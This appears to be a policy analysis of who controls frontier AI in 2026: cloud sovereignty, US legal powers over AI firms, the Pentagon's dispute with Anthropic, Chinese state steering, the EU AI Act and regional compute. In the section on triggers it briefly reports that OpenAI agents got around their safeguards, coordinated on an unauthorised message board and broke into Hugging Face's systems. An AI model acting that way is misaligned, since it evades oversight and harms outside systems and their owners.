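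AI also makes the data condition harder to meet. If a developer trains its next model on users' conversations, some of what users wrote could leave the region in the new model's weights, even if the original files remain there. At the second level and above, the proposed EU law would forbid foreign companies from training AI on data generated by the use of a cloud service. Irion warns that the ban does not clearly cover everything customers store in the service.

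| Condition | Closed US model on US servers | The same model in a US-owned European cloud | Foreign open-weight model on European-owned servers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keys | No | If the customer holds them | Yes |
| Operators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Updates | No | Partly | Yes, but new versions come from abroad |
| Courts | No | No | Mostly, if the host has no US business |
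| Weights | No | The copy is local, but its owner is foreign | Yes, if the licence allows it |
| Post-training | No | Only as the developer allows | Yes, with enough skill and chips |

Access to a model's weights does not always include the right to use them. Meta published the weights of Llama 4 in 2025, but the licence did not give companies based in the EU the right to use them.

### When updates and licences come from abroad

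Suppose an American developer installs its newest closed model in a German data centre with German staff. The developer encrypts the weights so that the host can run the model but not copy it, and gives the host a one-year licence. If the US government then forbids the export, the developer must withdraw the licence and can withhold the decryption keys. If an American company also owns the data centre, that owner would have to tell its German staff to switch the model off. Amazon says the leaders of its German companies must obey European law and act in the sovereign cloud's best interest, but nobody knows what they would do if those duties conflicted with an American order.

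Even if the staff kept the model running, it would soon be out of date, and they might not have the means to train a successor. Without control of post-training, they also could not repair the model when users found ways around its safeguards. Amazon's replica of the source code protects ordinary cloud services better than it would protect an AI model, because a database can stay useful for years if someone fixes its security flaws.

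When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, European customers lost access to them regardless of where their data was stored. The withdrawal came nine days after the European Commission presented its sovereignty package, according to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*.

If countries divided AI as they have divided the cloud, the result would probably be regional branches of a global service, running copies of the same few models under different access rules. A regional AGI system would need local control of its weights and post-training to survive a break with its foreign supplier, and it would eventually need the means to train new models.

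### Should the cloud be a public utility?

Nie and colleagues want American regulators to treat the cloud like electricity or water. AWS, Microsoft and Google together control nearly two-thirds of the world's cloud infrastructure. They give big customers and favoured AI developers discounts that smaller companies cannot get, much as railways once gave Standard Oil secret rebates of up to 50 per cent. They can also cut customers off, as Amazon did with the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Under the proposal, state utility commissions would require cloud companies to publish their prices, treat customers equally and make their systems work together.

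Computing power suits this kind of regulation better than AI models do, because a regulator can measure it and every customer can receive the same service. But state commissions seem the wrong bodies to regulate it. An electricity company's wires serve one area, while a data centre in Virginia may have customers in Texas and Japan. If each state set its own rules, 50 commissions could impose conflicting requirements on the same machines. Any duty to serve would also have to let providers keep checking suspicious customers.

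Opponents of utility regulation can reply that three large rivals are not a monopoly, and that customers can protect themselves by using several suppliers. Siemens uses American, European and Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, and Renault also mixes suppliers, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. Irion would have European public bodies use several clouds by default.

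Switching providers is easier for AI models than for the cloud services they run on. A company can often send its requests to a different model with small changes to its software, but moving a large database is slow and expensive. Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched cloud provider each year. Many companies that use several clouds run different work on each, so none is a backup for the others.

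Competition among cloud providers gives customers even less protection against governments. A German bank that divides its work between AWS, Microsoft and Google has some protection if one of them fails, but a single US order could bind all three. Siemens is in a stronger position because no one government controls all its models. Making the cloud a utility in the United States would not help the bank either, because the utility's regulators would be American.

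## How much control does the United States government already have over its AI companies?

The US government can cut a German bank off from its cloud provider or AI model only if a US law allows it. No single law gives the federal government authority over AI companies. Officials have relied on a 1950 defence-production law, military purchasing rules and export controls, all of which Congress wrote with other products in mind. These laws let the government stop a company from selling a model to foreigners or to the armed forces. They give it much less power to make a company change a model, and the Constitution would normally require it to pay for any company it took over.

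### The Defense Production Act

Besides giving defence orders priority, the Defense Production Act lets the president fund a larger supply of things the military needs. It also lets the president require companies to report on their production. This reporting power was the basis of the 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its detailed reporting rules.

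The government has not publicly used its power to place priority orders to obtain a frontier model, though Pentagon officials reportedly threatened Anthropic with it in February 2026. If the Pentagon had placed a priority order for a year's use of Claude, Anthropic would have had to serve it before other customers. But Commerce Department rules let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that it has never sold Claude without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government could reply that it wants the same model under a different contract.

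No court has settled this question, and the answer may depend on whether the limit is written into a contract or trained into the model's weights. Removing trained refusals takes engineering work rather than just a signature, so an order to remove them looks more like an order for a new product. Congress must also renew the Act regularly, and could narrow it or let its main powers lapse.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

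The Pentagon used purchasing law instead. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on keeping its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. After months of failed negotiations, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a national-security "supply chain risk" in March 2026.

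Such a designation lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Congress passed the laws that allow this mainly because it feared that foreign suppliers might spy on or sabotage American systems. Hegseth applied two of these laws to Anthropic, an American company, because of the conditions it placed on its product. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and Trump banned its products across the government.

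Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

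In October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. On 20 November, when the court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case, Morse (2026) forecast in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. The forecast rests on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

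Unless a higher court changes either ruling, the Pentagon can refuse to use Claude and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but it cannot stop them from using Claude for other customers. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Yet the Pentagon did not get the unrestricted access it wanted, because the power to exclude a supplier does not let it force that supplier to sell. The military may also have still needed Anthropic. The Cairo Review cites reports from June that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

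The dispute may affect companies outside it more than those involved. Under the Washington ruling, a developer's safety restrictions can themselves be a security risk. A developer negotiating with the Pentagon now knows that if it insists on such restrictions, it could lose business with defence contractors as well as the contract itself.

### Export controls

Export control is the strongest power the government has used on AI so far. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement through a general rule or by writing to a single company, so it can act within days. The requirement can cover foreign persons inside the United States as well as customers abroad. Congress exempted these decisions from most of the court review that agencies ordinarily face, but a company can still challenge them on constitutional grounds.

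The June 2026 licence order against Anthropic relied on this power and led the company to disable the models for everyone. But the law does not let the department ban sales to Americans, or force a company to hand over weights or accept military work. The department's rules also generally exempt technology that is already freely available, so they give it little control over published open-weight models.

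Officials can nevertheless trade an export licence for something they could not demand directly. In August 2025, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. An AI developer that earns much of its income abroad would be open to similar pressure, and the government might ask it for early access to a model instead of money.

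### Public shares in AI companies

The government can buy shares if the owners agree and it has the money. In Intel's case, most of the money came from grants the government had already promised the company. Frontier developers have no comparable grants to convert, and their shares would cost far more. OpenAI was seeking funding in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to reports cited in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). At that price, the 5 per cent stake that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government would be worth $70 billion, nearly eight times what the government agreed to pay for its Intel stake.

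Senator Sanders's 50 per cent tax on equity would avoid the expense, but Congress would have to approve it, and the owners would probably challenge it in court. They could argue that it is in effect a seizure of property, or that it is a "direct tax", which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. Trump can encourage companies to offer shares but cannot impose the tax without Congress. By early December 2026, the government had not announced a stake in any frontier developer.

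### Could the president seize an AI company?

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The owners sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that neither Congress nor the Constitution gave Truman the authority to seize the mills.

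Courts still judge presidential power by the test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a separate opinion. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the action goes against the will of Congress. The president's power is greatest over export licensing, because Congress authorised it. It would probably be weakest if the president seized an AI company on his own authority, because Congress let the Defense Production Act's requisition power lapse.

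A president might use an older law that allows seizure, such as the 1942 power over wire networks. A 1948 law, also still in force, lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. A court would have to decide whether a data centre counts as a wire network, or whether a model counts as military supplies. Judges often defer to the president on national security, so *Youngstown* makes a seizure legally risky but not impossible.

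The cost of compensation is a more dependable limit. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, and courts usually set it at market value. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a public share sale set out a path to a value above $2 trillion. That is about twice the US defence budget for 2026. The government might still owe compensation if it took only the weights, because the Supreme Court decided in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property.

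Regulating AI companies is much cheaper for the government than taking ownership of them. A rule that reduces a company's value usually does not count as a taking, which would require compensation, even if the loss is large. Courts consider how much the owner has lost, what investors could reasonably have expected, and what kind of action the government took. An export restriction could therefore cost Anthropic billions of dollars without the government owing it anything. This gives a president who wants control a strong reason to choose licensing over ownership, at least while AI companies are worth so much.

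### Early access and the White House Accord

Most of the other federal measures of 2026 depend on the companies' cooperation. Under the voluntary 30-day process in June's Executive Order 14409, officials test a model in classified conditions and keep the company's information confidential, but they cannot use the order to block a release.

In practice, companies may find it harder to refuse than the order suggests. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives believe the government expects early access to their most advanced models. Some senators complain that nobody knows what the government is testing for. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes a letter of 4 August in which Warner and four other Democrats asked for the standards that officials use to judge a model's risk. A company cannot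 easily tell whether it has passed a test with secret standards, so it depends more on officials' goodwill.

Senator Mark Warner also tried to make testing compulsory. In July, his office (2026) announced the Secure AI Development Act, which would set up "a mandatory secure testing environment" for the most advanced models before deployment. On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass another safety bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets any senator block a bill. The Republican Ted Cruz blocked it, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026).

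The resistance did not simply follow party lines. Earlier in September, the Republican John Kennedy had failed in the same way with a bill for an AI "kill switch" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). Senate negotiators from both parties had also been working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but those talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The Senate never voted on compulsory testing, so these events don't prove that a majority opposes it.

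On the day that Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that they promised:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems.
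2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord creates no legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding". On 3 December, the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by that date to review compliance, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

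This could still improve safety, since an outside auditor might find a fault the company missed or ignored. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the auditor reports to the company's board, not to the government. The Accord therefore gives the government even less control than disclosure, the lowest rung of the ladder of control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

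The promises might gain some legal force later. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, and has long done so when businesses break their own privacy policies. It could choose to bring a case against a company that announced an audit and never held one. The FTC's chairman leads the AI task force with the director of national intelligence (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

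### State laws and federal pre-emption

The main American laws written specifically for frontier developers are state laws. California's SB 53 is a disclosure rule that requires the largest companies to publish their safety and security protocols and report the most critical safety incidents. It also protects employees who report dangers, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier-safety laws.

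Developers usually offer the same model across the country, so a rule in one large state can change what people receive in the other 49. Supporters of a single federal standard argue that this lets California govern people who cannot vote there, and that conflicting state rules would burden small companies most. Supporters of state law reply that Congress has not passed a standard. If it cancelled the state laws without replacing them, developers would face almost no binding safety rules.

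Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, which lawyers call pre-emption. Congress can pre-empt state laws by statute, but an agency can do so only within the powers Congress has given it, and a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against an attempt to stop states from regulating AI, as Senator Mark Warner's office notes.

The administration then tried other methods, which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is invalid where it conflicts with federal regulation.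 The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law.

Colorado had already replaced its law in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC complained that the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. Colorado's politicians had doubts about the original law long before anyone sued, but the lawsuits may have encouraged the change. If they did, the federal government helped weaken a state law without establishing that it had the power to override it.

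The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and submit to independent audits, according to *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Trahan's office. They would also have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and the government would keep a public register of them, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Unlike the Accord, the bill would put these duties into federal law.

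Its effect on the states is still in dispute. A draft that the two representatives published in June would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would stop states from placing new duties on developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. In November, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", which would keep any state law that protects people more than the federal one. A state could then keep a rule requiring incident reports within 24 hours, but not one allowing 15 days.

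Many comparisons would be harder. A state might require more audits but publish less about the results, so the bill would need to specify who decides whether its law is "more protective". By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general pre-emption of state AI laws. Democrats will control the House from January, which improves the chances of a federal minimum that states can exceed.

### Is soft nationalisation already under way?

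The Cairo Review argues that the leading companies remain private but "increasingly operate like regulated strategic infrastructure", and that the government is gaining influence over what they release. The table places the main federal measures of 2026 on the ladder of control.

| Measure | Place on the ladder | Can the government enforce it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House Accord | Below disclosure | No, except perhaps by punishing broken promises |
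| June executive order | Testing before release | No |
| Licence order for two Anthropic models | Licensing, then directed access | Yes |
| Supply-chain designation | Outside the ladder, because it restricts buyers | Yes, for Pentagon work |
| Proposed public stakes | Equity stake | Only with the owners' consent or a new law |

Soft nationalisation begins at licensing, so only the licence order clearly qualifies. It applied to two models from one company. The Cairo Review expected that episode to strengthen the case for formal reviews and mandatory reporting. Instead, the Senate failed to pass its safety bills, and the White House asked companies to hire their own auditors. So far, the United States has shown that it can take control of a release in an emergency but has not set up a lasting system for doing so.

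However, a government that can cut off a company's foreign customers within days may not need formal rules, because the company will try to keep officials happy. Companies could then police themselves in public while privately doing much of what officials want. This is hard to test from outside, but if a leading developer refused to give the government early access to its model, released it anyway and suffered no consequences, that would count against the theory. The Cairo Review also predicted that control would grow more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation, and the events of 2026 fit that prediction fairly well.

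The article names four triggers that could push Washington towards harder control. Three of them have at least partly occurred since June, yet the main federal response has been the Accord. Dangerous events may therefore matter less than whether the president and Congress want more control.

1. **A model crosses a widely recognised danger threshold.** This has happened in cybersecurity. OpenAI's agents got around their safeguards, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests.
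2. **The government loses sight of what companies are doing.** The evidence is suggestive. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If officials did not hear those warnings either, they learned of the danger too late to prevent the break-ins. The voluntary testing route would not necessarily have helped, because a model can cause harm inside a company before anyone proposes to release it.
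3. **The military comes to depend on frontier models.** The Pentagon wanted Claude badly enough to spend months negotiating over it, and the appeals court took seriously the danger of a model failing during an operation. But the Pentagon then excluded the supplier instead of forcing it to deliver, which suggests that it thought it could manage with other companies' models. This trigger would become much stronger if only one company had a model good enough for an important military task.
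4. **A geopolitical shock threatens the American lead.** No clear example had occurred by early December. The Cairo Review has in mind a Chinese breakthrough, a major loophole that gives a rival access to chips abroad, or proof that a rival has combined frontier models with its military or intelligence systems in a threatening way. Chinese developers were still close behind the American leaders, but a small gap that has lasted for some time is less likely to cause alarm in Washington than a sudden reversal.

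## How do China, Europe and other regions control AI, and can they build their own?

In June 2026 the US government had to improvise a way to keep two AI models from foreigners. China and the European Union already had permanent rules for AI developers. China makes companies register chatbots before the public can use them, and the EU sets duties for anyone who supplies a powerful model there. But building a leading model depends more on chips, money and researchers than on law, and neither China nor the EU can count on having one of its own.

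### How Beijing steers private labs

Most of China's leading AI developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, are private companies. The Cairo Review calls the government's approach "state steering", which means influencing the companies through many separate powers instead of owning them.

Registration is the most direct of these powers. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. The assessment covers political content as well as safety. Companies do not have to register models they use only for their own research. This counts as licensing on the ladder of control, and China introduced it almost three years before the US licence order.

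The state also influences how much computing power each company gets. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) describes a draft plan for a national network of AI data centres in which 80 per cent of the chips would be Chinese. The plan's target is 2028, though China may not be able to make enough chips by then. The current five-year plan also covers government leasing of computing power and a national system for monitoring and allocating it. A lab that relied on state computers would find it hard to refuse an official request.

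Government purchasing has a similar effect. The agency that oversees China's largest state-owned companies is pushing them to invest in computing and work with AI developers. These companies run the main telephone networks and most of the electricity grid, so a developer that wants their business has a reason to follow government standards even when no law requires it.

Government steering of AI companies can backfire. In 2025 Chinese officials reportedly encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, instead of Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that using Huawei's chips delayed the model.

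### When might Beijing go further?

The Cairo Review suggests five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder control:

1. One lab or model becomes indispensable, and the company resists official guidance.
2. A model contributes to a serious cyberattack, biological threat or social unrest, or spreads political information that censors cannot contain.
3. A war or severe crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's supply of computing power.
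4. American or allied labs cross a dangerous capability threshold while China depends on private companies whose interests differ from the state's.
5. Leading labs escape state control by relying on foreign data centres or foreign investors.

Even then, according to the article, Beijing would probably start with tighter licensing, a stronger Communist Party presence inside companies, compulsory government access and limits on foreigners' use of Chinese models. It would take ownership of the companies only if these measures failed.

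The fifth condition has already been partly met. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained models in South-East Asian data centres, where they can use Nvidia chips. Beijing did not take over either company, which suggests that it will tolerate a lot while Chinese chips are scarce.

The main argument against a state takeover of Chinese labs is the same as in the United States, that the labs would lose talent and slow down. Chinese labs also depend on commercial customers, contact with researchers abroad and the freedom to try unusual designs. They could lose these if their managers had to spend their time reporting to officials. Officials seem to understand the danger, since Chinese policy documents promise better pay, easier movement between companies and research institutes, and support for private firms. The Cairo Review argues that the bigger risk is gradual, with each new requirement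 making the labs a little slower.

Chinese researchers are less free to leave than those in California, which weakens the argument somewhat. In 2025, DeepSeek reportedly restricted some employees' foreign travel. But a travel ban cannot make researchers inventive, and it would discourage Chinese researchers abroad from returning. Automated research could weaken the argument further, as it could in the United States.

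### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The developer must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

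The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computational operations. Its developer must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any risks found. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, but it did not propose changing the dates for models.

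The European Commission supervises the models through its AI Office, while national authorities police most uses of AI. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike China, the EU does not require official approval before launch. It relies instead on compulsory disclosure and testing, and on the power to intervene later.

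The EU can use the Act to keep a dangerous model out of Europe, but not to make a foreign company supply a useful one. The European Commission acknowledges that the Act "does not cover aspects of sovereignty". It responded with the technology sovereignty package of 3 June 2026.

### How much money is in the sovereignty package?

The package contains two draft laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act, plus a strategy for open-source software and a plan for AI in the energy system. The Cloud and AI Development Act contains the cloud rules for public bodies and aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Each country with new data centres would have to designate a zone where developers get permits faster.

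The package's investment target is €422 billion over about a decade, according to Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026). Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) breaks this down into €200 billion for data centres, €120 billion for chips, €100 billion for cloud, AI and gigafactories (very large computing sites), and €2 billion for open-source software. The Commission does not have most of this money but hopes to attract it. Agence Europe's *€320 billion needed over 10 years to strengthen EU's autonomy* reports that the Commission expects private investors to pay for most of the data centres.

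The Cloud and AI Development Act's own budget is tiny by comparison. The European Commission asks for €34.6 million from the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, mostly to pay 25 staff, and expects another €54.3 million in fees from public bodies that use its services. Larger sums would have to come from other EU programmes, chiefly a proposed European Competitiveness Fund that governments are still negotiating. The Commission also wants a public fund to buy shares in technology companies, but it has not said how big the fund would be, according to Startmag's *Microchips, data centers and a sovereign fund*.

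Under the draft law's scheme for frontier models, at least three member states would pool computing time for a "frontier AI priority project", and the EU would at least match their contribution. Both contributions would depend on available capacity, so the scheme would divide up time on Europe's public computers without guaranteeing that they are big enough for frontier models.

Blancato (2026), in *EU Tech Sovereignty Package*, calls the package an important step but doubts that it will do much for chip manufacturing. The EU's share of world chip production has stayed between 8 and 10 per cent since the 1990s, and the first Chips Act did not raise it. The new act would support a factory for the most advanced AI chips, at a cost of around €30 billion. Blancato adds that the package does not require governments to buy European products, partly because the Commission wanted to avoid American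 retaliation. American cloud companies could therefore be among those that benefit most from the package's faster permits.

### Four national model programmes

Some smaller countries have already trained their own models. The computation needed to train a standard model is roughly

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

Two Swiss public universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. The model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so training took about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a sixteenth of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations at which the Biden administration wanted to control exports of model weights.

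| Country | Trained from scratch | Built on foreign models | Cost | Results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switzerland | Apertus, 70 billion parameters | None | About 6 million chip-hours, or perhaps $15 million at rental prices | Strong among models with fully public data and code, but far behind commercial leaders |
| South Korea | LG's K-EXAONE, 236 billion parameters | Naver's entry used part of a Chinese model | About $380 million for a competition between several companies | K-EXAONE slightly beat an older Chinese model of similar size on average across 13 tests |
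| India | Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model | The earlier Sarvam-M adapted a French model | About $1.25 billion over five years, including subsidised computing and support for start-ups | Good coverage of Indian languages, but well below the frontier |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon 180B and K2-V2 | The first K2 Think adapted a Chinese model | No total published | K2 Think was good at mathematics for its size |

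All four countries have relied on Nvidia chips. Falcon's developers rented theirs from Amazon, so even a model built without foreign weights can depend on an American cloud. Switzerland had one advantage, because it trained Apertus on a public supercomputer it already owned.

South Korea's competition shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as a national model. The government wants a model with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leaders, and it eliminates weaker teams in stages. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, one of the country's biggest technology companies, after finding that the part of Naver's model that processes images used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The rest of the model was Naver's own. The rule was strict, since Naver could have run and modified those weights without Alibaba's permission. It makes more sense if the aim is to teach Korean engineers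 to build every part, a skill they will need if Chinese companies stop publishing their models.

Adapting a foreign model is much cheaper than building one, and for many purposes it works better. A government that mainly wants a good assistant for Hindi-speaking farmers might get more from further training a strong open-weight model than from building a weaker one. But the original developer has already made many choices about what the model knows and how it behaves, and whoever adapts it may not know what they were.

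### Running a model takes far fewer chips

A region can run a model it did not train. JUPITER, a European public supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips with 96 gigabytes of fast memory each. Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights would fill about 30 of these chips, and running the model would take more chips for working memory. The machine could still hold several hundred copies, each serving many users at once.

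Europe could therefore keep a capable AI system running even if every American company withdrew. The quality of that system would depend on Chinese developers, who publish the best open-weight models. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) places China "at the frontier of the global model race". jhallard estimates that Chinese models were about seven months behind the American leaders in early 2026. France's Mistral, the EU's strongest developer, is further behind. If Beijing restricted foreign access to new models, Europe would be left with those already published.

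### Can China train the next model on its own chips?

China's difficulty is with chips, not electricity. Everlyn and colleagues count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, but Chinese chips do less computation per watt.

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that it holds about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type, together equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling equipment in satellite photographs, worked out how much heat it could remove, and inferred how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips each building held.

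Huawei's Horinger site has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. The capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

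A country can have many sites, and a company can spread a training run over several of them. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, has reportedly finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it (James, 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*). If the whole site ran as efficiently as Horinger, it would have about two-fifths of Colossus 2's current capacity.

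Chip production gives a better idea of the gap between China and the United States. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) forecasts that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. The main constraint at first is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026, but 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, however, it expects Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times.

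American policy could change this quickly. The Trump administration decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

China seems able to train strong models without Nvidia chips, but doing so costs more and leaves much less room for experiments. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Tech Buzz China examines whether this is technically plausible. The number of chips is no obstacle, since Switzerland trained Apertus on about 4,000 Nvidia chips, but the software may be. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes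 the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

### Is regional AGI feasible elsewhere?

Europe's position is weaker than China's because it has no domestic supplier of leading AI chips. Its main hope for large training runs is the gigafactories, with about 100,000 processors each. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) announced in June that a call for tenders was about to open. Five gigafactories using Nvidia's current chips, each about as powerful as 2.5 H100s, would together have the equivalent of 1.25 million H100s, slightly more than Colossus 2 has now. But if they opened 21 months from now and the size of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, the largest would by then be eight times as big as Colossus 2 is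 today.

Money is also a problem. In June, Mistral was reportedly trying to raise $3.5 billion. That would pay for two final training runs in 2026, when each is forecast to cost $1.5 billion, but less than a fifth of one in 2030, when the forecast cost is $18 billion.

| Region | Can it run a strong model by itself? | Can it train near the frontier? | Can it do so without foreign chips? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
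| United States | Yes | Yes | No, because Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips |
| China | Yes | Yes, some months behind | Partly, at higher cost and smaller scale |
| European Union | Yes, with open weights | Not yet | No |
| South Korea, India and the Gulf | Yes, with open weights | Not yet | No |

Buying AI chips from China would not free other regions from American control for now. Huawei has shelved the international launch of its AI chips because Chinese demand exceeds supply, according to Shilov (2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). The Gulf states have money and energy, but they need US licences for the Nvidia chips in their largest planned data centres.

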